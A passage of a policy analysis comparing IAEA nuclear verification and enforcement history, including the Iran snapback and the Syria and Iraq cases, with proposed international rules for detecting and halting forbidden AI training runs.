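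The November draft also lets any member state act without first getting its council's approval when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. They are supposed to be a last resort, after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. The council would review each action afterwards by consensus, so either the United States or China could block condemnation of its own strike.

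Protective Actions would shorten the delay by letting a government act without waiting for a finding. But they might also make findings harder to reach. In 2005, some members of the Board feared that reporting Iran could lead to war. Under this draft, a finding could come with an explicit recommendation to use force, which would give a cautious government more reason to ask for a delay.

### The 24 IAEA tools

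Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The paper goes through 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states, and looks for an equivalent of each in checking AI models or computing hardware. Krawec rates them on how technically complex they are, whether they need cooperation between governments, who would be willing to use them and how soon they could be ready. Three examples come out very differently:

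- A database of open-source information rates high. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific articles and social media posts automatically, twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting rates medium. States can send the IAEA trade data and other information beyond what they owe it, sometimes monthly or quarterly where the formal reports are annual. AI companies already publish some information about their models and could add more, but only if they want to.
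- A compulsory inventory rates low. States give the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each plant, and data centres could do the same for their chips. That would need an international body with the power to demand the list.

The MIRI drafts depend on registers of chip clusters, the kind of tool that Krawec considers least feasible for now. Each member state would have to submit its register within 120 days of the agreement's start and, in the November draft, update it at least every 90 days. The two positions are compatible because Krawec asks what people could do without an agency, while the drafts would create the missing authority.

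The open-source database could shorten the time it takes to learn of a breach. The IAEA found out about Egypt's undeclared work from scientific publications, and a large data centre leaves traces in company announcements and shipping records. The rest of the IAEA's routine is less suited to AI, because the agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, and a developer could finish several training runs in that time.

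Krawec covers technical tools that help the secretariat work out whether a state is complying, but not the political decision that follows, when the Board votes on the findings. Better tools might therefore have shortened the investigation of Syria, but not the time the Board took to decide on Iran.

### Critics of the IAEA as a model

Critics have often called the IAEA an unworkable model for AI. Krawec cites several, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who consider nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for governing AI, and Ian Stewart, who argued in 2023 that the IAEA model may not be the best one. Krawec summarises their objections as general differences in the technology, in how enforceable the rules would be, and in the role of states. Krawec replies that these objections apply to the IAEA as a whole and leave open whether particular tools could be useful.

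The objection about technology has some force, since AI weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium. The MIRI drafts propose counting chips instead, which are physical and expensive, and the most advanced of which are made in a handful of factories. That could work as long as dangerous models need many chips. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because they cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They concede that the agreement would be vulnerable if a method that needed far fewer chips succeeded.

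Both drafts make each government responsible for everyone in its territory, as the IAEA's agreements do for nuclear material. This makes it less of an obstacle that private companies build most advanced AI.

Of the objections, the one about enforcement has the strongest support in the nuclear record, though the record does not show that AI is a special case. The Board and the Security Council had trouble acting against determined states even when inspectors had found physical evidence. Basing an AI agency on a model other than the IAEA would help only if the new model changed who decides. The November draft changes this by giving the decision to the two governments whose AI programmes it would most need to restrain.

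## Rules that would bring a finding sooner, and the errors they risk

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, 30 days after three governments asked for them and despite objections from Russia and China. The Security Council had agreed in 2015 that the sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. An AI agency could adopt similar rules to shorten the delays seen in the nuclear cases. But the three governments waited six years before using the rule, and a faster procedure leaves less time to notice that an accusation is wrong.

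### A duty to share intelligence early

Governments often know about a breach before the agency does, so a duty to share what they know would shorten information time. The IAEA's members have only a weak duty to share, because Article VIII.A of the Statute says each member "should" provide information that would be helpful "in the judgment of the member". Under that wording, governments broke no rule when they withheld their evidence about Syria's reactor. The United States also knew about at least some of Iran's secret sites before an opposition group announced them in 2002, according to former American officials cited by the Congressional Research Service.

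The most useful information about a training run might come from trade rather than spying. A government that licenses exports of AI chips knows roughly how many it has let another country buy, and it could send the AI agency those figures every month. Goldschmidt (2008) wanted governments to report exports of sensitive nuclear equipment in this way. His example is a 1998 contract between Iran and a Russian supplier for laser equipment intended for an undeclared enrichment site at Lashkar Ab'ad. IAEA experts thought the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium. If the Russian government knew of the contract, a duty to report it would have given the IAEA a reason to ask about the site years earlier than it did.

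A duty to report exports is also easier to enforce than a duty to share intelligence. An auditor can compare a government's export licences with its reports to the agency, but nobody can easily prove what an intelligence service knew, or when. A government that wanted to protect a source or plan an air strike would probably withhold its intelligence whatever the treaty required.

The intelligence may also be false. In early February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. About a month later ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were not authentic. The agency could expose the forgery only because it had the documents, which is another argument for sharing early. But it needed time to check them, so a duty to share can shorten information time while lengthening investigation time, which offsets part of the gain.

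### A deadline for letting inspectors in

An agency could shorten investigations by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Suppose the rules gave a government seven days to open a suspected data centre, hand over its computing logs and let inspectors interview its engineers. If the government did not comply, the secretariat could report a breach on the eighth day without showing what the chips had computed.

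Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a "challenge inspection" must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The IAEA's rules are looser, and Goldschmidt complained that even the additional protocol sets no deadlines for some of the information it requires.

A deadline would have made the biggest difference in Syria's case. With one, Syria's refusals after June 2008 could have given the Board a documented breach before the end of that year, without anyone having to infer anything about a buried building.

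With a deadline, governments would argue about what counts as a refusal. In September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors service their monitoring equipment, then admitted them everywhere except a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran said the agreement did not cover the workshop, which was still under investigation after an attack that June. Grossi reported that the agreement made no such exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not get its new cameras into the workshop until December, about three months after the agreement. An AI developer could likewise admit inspectors to its data centers but withhold its logs, citing a police inquiry or trade secrets, and finish a 90-day training run before the dispute was resolved.

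Some states may be unable to comply in time. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Iran had let inspectors return to undamaged facilities but had given them neither access to the bombed ones nor information about them. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "materially impracticable". Danger may explain the lack of access better than the lack of information. Still, it would make no sense for a deadline to keep running while a site was under attack. The agency would need the power to pause the deadline, and accused governments would always ask it to do so.

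Iraq's case shows a more serious danger. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach". Iraq had destroyed much of its old stock in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. A deadline is fair when a government only has to let inspectors in or hand over an existing file, but much less fair when it has to prove that something does not exist. An AI agency should therefore set deadlines for access and not for convincing explanations.

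A deadline can also bind the agency itself, which may then close a case too early. For years the IAEA made little progress on whether Iran had once worked on nuclear weapons, and ten meetings with Iran between January 2012 and May 2013 did not settle the question. In July 2015 the two sides agreed on a road map with dates for each step. Amano delivered his final assessment 141 days later, and the Board closed the matter that December. But the deadline had ended the inquiry before the agency knew about all the relevant sites. The three undeclared sites behind the 2025 finding belonged to a secret programme from the period Amano's assessment covered.

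### A temporary halt before any finding

A temporary halt stops the suspected activity during the investigation and the vote, so that a finding can still come in time even though neither step is any shorter. For a training run, the agency would order the developer to save the model's weights and stop. Inspectors would check that the chips were idle or doing other work. A lawful run could resume afterwards.

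Article 40 of the UN Charter already lets the Security Council call for similar provisional measures before it decides how to respond to a threat, without prejudice to the rights of those involved. The Council used this article in July 2006 to require Iran to suspend enrichment, almost three years after the IAEA's Board had first asked it to. A halt to a training run would help only if somebody could order it within days, so the agency's director would probably need the power to order it, with member governments reviewing the order afterwards.

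Such a power would be easy to abuse. A government whose companies were behind could raise a suspicion against a foreign rival and delay it by a month. Amodei considers a lead of six weeks very substantial, so even a mistaken halt would help a competitor. The agency could discourage this by requiring some evidence before it acted and by making the accusing government pay for a wrongful halt, but governments would then be less willing to report honest suspicions.

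A halt can also reduce the pressure to reach a finding. Iran's voluntary suspension between 2003 and 2005 gave the Board a reason to put off its finding. An automatic end date would keep a halt from replacing a ruling, but it would also reward a guilty government that stalled until the halt ran out. One solution is to extend the halt by a day for every day that inspectors wait for access.

None of this works at a site the agency does not know about. Inspectors would also have to watch for copies of the saved weights.

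### A finding that stands unless the Board rejects it

Reversed voting would shorten the time the Board takes to decide. The secretariat would report a breach, and the report would become the agency's finding after perhaps ten days unless a majority of the Board voted against it. Abstentions could no longer delay a finding. Eleven of the IAEA's 35 governors abstained on Syria in 2011, and eleven abstained on Iran in 2025. If the secretariat reported a forbidden training run on day 40, the finding would take effect on day 50.

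Under this rule, ElBaradei's November 2003 report would have become a finding before the end of that month unless a majority had voted to reject it. Governors would have found it awkward to vote that Iran's breaches were not noncompliance when they were about to "strongly deplore" them in a resolution. They might still have voted to postpone the question, so the rule would have to forbid postponement or limit it to a few days.

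The political pressure would then fall on the Director General. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009), Christopher Ford, who worked at the State Department and attended Board meetings on Iran from 2003, accuses ElBaradei of trying to protect Iran. His account is openly hostile, but if he is even partly right, a rule that made the Director General's report decisive could have led ElBaradei to make it vaguer or send it later. The Board also appoints the Director General, who might hesitate to issue a report that took effect over the objections of powerful members. Reversed voting could therefore move the delay from the Board's decision to the investigation, where outsiders would find it harder to see.

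### Snapback

The Security Council applied a reversed vote to Iran under Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously in July 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal with Iran. The resolution lifted the UN's earlier sanctions once Iran had carried out its first commitments, and included a procedure for restoring them that diplomats call "snapback". The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

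1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, its six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again after the thirtieth day.
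4. If the government that complained tells the Council in time that the problem is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions. Under this procedure the vote was on keeping sanctions lifted, so a single veto could bring them back, and neither Russia nor China could prevent that.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, so the resolution failed without needing a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for diplomacy, but the proposal lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

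The reversed vote almost certainly changed the outcome. Nine votes are enough to adopt a Council resolution if no permanent member objects, but Russia and China would surely have vetoed an ordinary proposal for new sanctions. The reversed vote was also faster than the process in 2006, when the Council took almost six months after the Board's report to impose its first binding demand on Iran.

The 30 days do not include the time the three European governments took to start the procedure. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since July 2019, more than six years before the governments notified the Council. A deadline also does little to speed up a decision if the parties can extend it whenever they like. The deal had its own dispute process, with time limits measured in days, and the governments invoked it on 14 January 2020. A chart by Iran Watch, which follows Iran's weapons programmes,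 shows that they extended the discussions nine days later and then, on 4 February, extended them indefinitely.

Another deadline may have finally made the three governments act. Snapback itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so they had to use it by the middle of September or lose it. An AI agency could likewise give a government that knows of a breach a limited time to complain about it. But governments afraid of losing the right to complain might then make weak complaints.

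The threat of snapback had some effect. Twelve days after the notification, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on resuming inspections. Britain, France and Germany had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. But France told the Council that Iran had not met even a minimal demand on its uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

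After the sanctions returned, Iran declared the accord void, and it formally ended it in November. Iran had taken no steps to carry out the accord, according to an IAEA report from earlier that month that Davenport cites, so the loss was smaller than it looks. Still, the three governments had used up their threat and got little in return.

### Disputes over whether snapback was valid

China, Russia and Iran reject the result. In a joint letter of 18 October 2025 they argued that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because they had stopped meeting their own commitments under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute process. Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant. The text supports Britain on this point, since the paragraph that starts the countdown refers only to what the notifying government "believes". But Russia had already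 told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and no court has settled the question.

The United States had run into a similar dispute in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback after leaving the deal. The Council's president replied that a government that had withdrawn could not use the procedure, and Secretary-General António Guterres took no action because most Council members agreed. Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, then reversed its position in February 2021. Governments that could no longer block the sanctions with a vote argued about who had the right to start the procedure. An AI agency would therefore have to define precisely who can trigger an automatic measure and who rules on a challenge.

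Automatic sanctions also need people to enforce them. Snapback authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved its members, and Russia and China vetoed the panel's extension in September 2026. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that a Russian veto had also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. France said it would study how to ensure governments enforced the Iran sanctions. One possibility, according to the same report, is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States. An AI agency would have the same weakness if it restored a ban on chip sales by reversed vote but needed an ordinary vote to appoint the inspectors.

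Reversed voting would work especially badly in a council of only the United States and China, such as the one in MIRI's later draft. Either country could stop the other's training at will by making an accusation and then refusing to lift the measures, so neither is likely to accept such a rule.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

The fifth rule would set the consequences before anyone knows which state will break its agreement. It would mainly shorten the response time, because governments would not have to negotiate a new response to each case. Goldschmidt has been its most persistent advocate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006) announced his call for a "generic and binding" Security Council resolution on 10 January 2006, and he was still arguing for it in 2018.

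Under his 2018 version, the Council would decide in advance that a finding of noncompliance leads to a resolution on the state concerned, whenever the IAEA asks for one. That resolution would do three things:

- It would give inspectors wider access until they could conclude that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.
- It would require the state to suspend all work related to nuclear fuel immediately.
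- It would require the state to accept safeguards on each of its facilities that would continue even if it left the NPT.

If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was complying, the Council would meet at once to adopt sanctions. The permanent members could still veto the sanctions, and the resolution would not fix their severity in advance, but Goldschmidt argues that it would make early sanctions much more likely.

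Wider access for inspectors is the part an AI agency could most easily borrow. Goldschmidt's 2008 study lists five areas in which inspectors need more authority: information, people, locations, documents and data, and practical matters such as visas, freedom of movement and the right to record meetings. He would include military sites, with arrangements to protect secrets unrelated to the investigation. In a data centre, these powers would let inspectors question engineers, read training logs and compare chip purchases with the number of chips in the building.

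His 60-day limit is too slow for a training run. If the agency made its finding on day 30 of a 90-day run, the developer could ignore the order to stop and finish on the day the limit expired, before the Council had met to discuss sanctions. The 2008 version was slower. It gave the state 60 days to cooperate with inspectors before the Council ordered it to suspend sensitive work, and another 60 days before other countries had to end military cooperation with it. An AI agency would need limits of a few days, which would leave a government very little time to comply and the agency little time to check.

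### Whether automatic consequences would speed up a finding

Goldschmidt believed that his resolution would have shortened decision time too. If it had existed before 2003, he wrote, the Board would most likely have reported Iran that November, because Iran could not have traded cooperation and a suspension for the Board's restraint. His argument plausibly accounts for the European bargain, but many governments on the Board also feared that a report could lead to war, and automatic consequences might have made them more reluctant to vote for a finding. His plan also depends on the agency asking the Council to act. The Board could make a finding and then delay that request, as it has twice delayed its report.

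Ford's main objection was that the plan would move the decision on penalties from the Security Council to the IAEA Board. Normally the Council can act only if its five permanent members agree. Under an automatic rule, a finding by the Board would lead to penalties unless all five agreed to stop them. Ford thought the Board was already badly politicised and expected this to make it worse. He also doubted that Russia or China would accept a rule designed to get around their vetoes.

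Six years later they accepted one, called snapback. It shows that permanent members may agree to automatic consequences under narrow conditions. Snapback applied to a single country, expired after ten years, and restored only sanctions that Russia and China had once allowed the Council to adopt. The Council also declared that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. A permanent rule for all states therefore looks unlikely.

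Goldschmidt separately proposed that the permanent members declare that none of them intended to be the only one to veto sanctions against a state that leaves the NPT. This might have helped while China was the main obstacle to action on North Korea, but it would not have helped on Iran in 2026, when Russia and China vetoed together.

Ford also criticised a much harsher plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official. If a state refused to correct a material breach within a set time, the Council would give it two more weeks. It would then cut off trade in week 3 and air travel in week 5, impose a blockade in week 7 and take military action in week 9. This timetable would fit within a 90-day training run, but a mistaken finding could lead to war within about two months.

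Ford also worried that a state could escape penalties with a superficial correction. When inspectors discovered a secret site, Iran often let them in eventually and kept whatever the site had produced. A rule that excuses any state that corrects its breach would make secret work nearly risk-free. The same could happen in AI if a developer caught training a forbidden model could register the run afterwards and keep the weights. Ford still supported the more modest part of Goldschmidt's plan, the extra powers for inspectors, and that seems the best place to start with AI as well.

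### The case for taking longer

An accused government may have a good explanation. In 2023 the IAEA had to explain particles at Iran's Fordow plant that contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, close to weapons grade. It later considered its questions about them resolved. If the rules had required a finding of noncompliance within days of the measurement, the agency might have had to withdraw it. An AI agency's inspectors would face similar uncertainty, because a burst of computing that resembles a forbidden run could be a set of permitted experiments. The developer would need at least enough time to produce its records and explain them.

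Iraq is the clearest warning against haste. Inspectors returned there in late November 2002, after almost four years away. In January ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that if Iraq cooperated, they could give credible assurance within a few months that it had no such programme. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, by then in charge of the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months rather than weeks or years. The United States invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

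No vote by the IAEA Board caused the Iraq war, and a slower procedure would not have prevented it. The Board never found that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the inspectors were right to doubt the accusation. But a rule that counted unanswered questions against Iraq after 60 or 90 days would have produced a false finding, which would have given governments that wanted a war a better legal argument for it. The risk is greatest where a finding automatically triggers the use of force, as in Ramberg's plan.

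Waiting can also leave time for a deal. Governments have more to offer a state before they punish it, and Iran reached the Cairo agreement while it still hoped to avoid sanctions. If the penalty is automatic, governments can't offer to withhold it unless the rule lets them stop the process, as snapback lets the complaining government do.

A quick finding need not end a bargain, however. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council in March 2004. The Council adopted no resolution, and its president welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes the following month. An AI agency could reserve automatic penalties for governments that keep refusing to cooperate and let others correct a breach under inspection, provided they could not keep the forbidden model.

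The value of waiting also depends on what the accused state can do in the meantime. Iran's suspension held back enrichment at Natanz while the Europeans negotiated, so the delay did less harm than its length suggests. If an AI developer keeps training during talks, there may be nothing left to bargain over by the time the talks end. A temporary halt to training would therefore give the accused time to answer and preserve the chance of a deal.

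### A wrongful halt compared with a missed run

A simple calculation shows when an agency should order a halt on suspicion. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that:

- a suspected run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each, so a 30-day halt wastes $180 million of computing
- the delay costs the developer another $320 million in lost business, for a total of $500 million
- halting an illegal run gives inspectors an even chance of stopping it for good.

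If one in ten of the suspected runs is illegal, the agency will halt nine lawful runs for every illegal one. Halting those nine lawful runs costs $4.5 billion, and the agency has a 50% chance of stopping the illegal run. The halts are worth their cost if the illegal run would do more than $9 billion of harm.

| Share of suspected runs that are illegal | Wrongful halts for each illegal run | Harm from a missed run at which halting breaks even |
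|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | $9 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | $99 billion |

Someone who thinks that a forbidden model could cause a global catastrophe will accept even the last row. But a run just above MIRI's proposed limit might do so little harm that even the first row would be unacceptable. It would therefore make sense to require stronger evidence for a small run than for a very large one. The calculation also leaves out harms that are hard to quantify, such as a government leaving the agreement after a series of false accusations.

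The assumption that inspectors need 30 days may be the least realistic one. Even in Romania, the secretariat needed about seven weeks. If inspectors needed 60 days, each wrongful halt would cost about twice as much. Every figure in the last column would also about double, unless the extra time made inspectors more likely to stop an illegal run.

Inspectors who already worked inside the data centre and could read its logs might need only three days. A wrongful halt would then cost about $50 million. If they were still as likely to stop an illegal run, the break-even harm in the one-in-ten case would fall from $9 billion to $900 million. A rival would also gain three days from a false accusation instead of a month.
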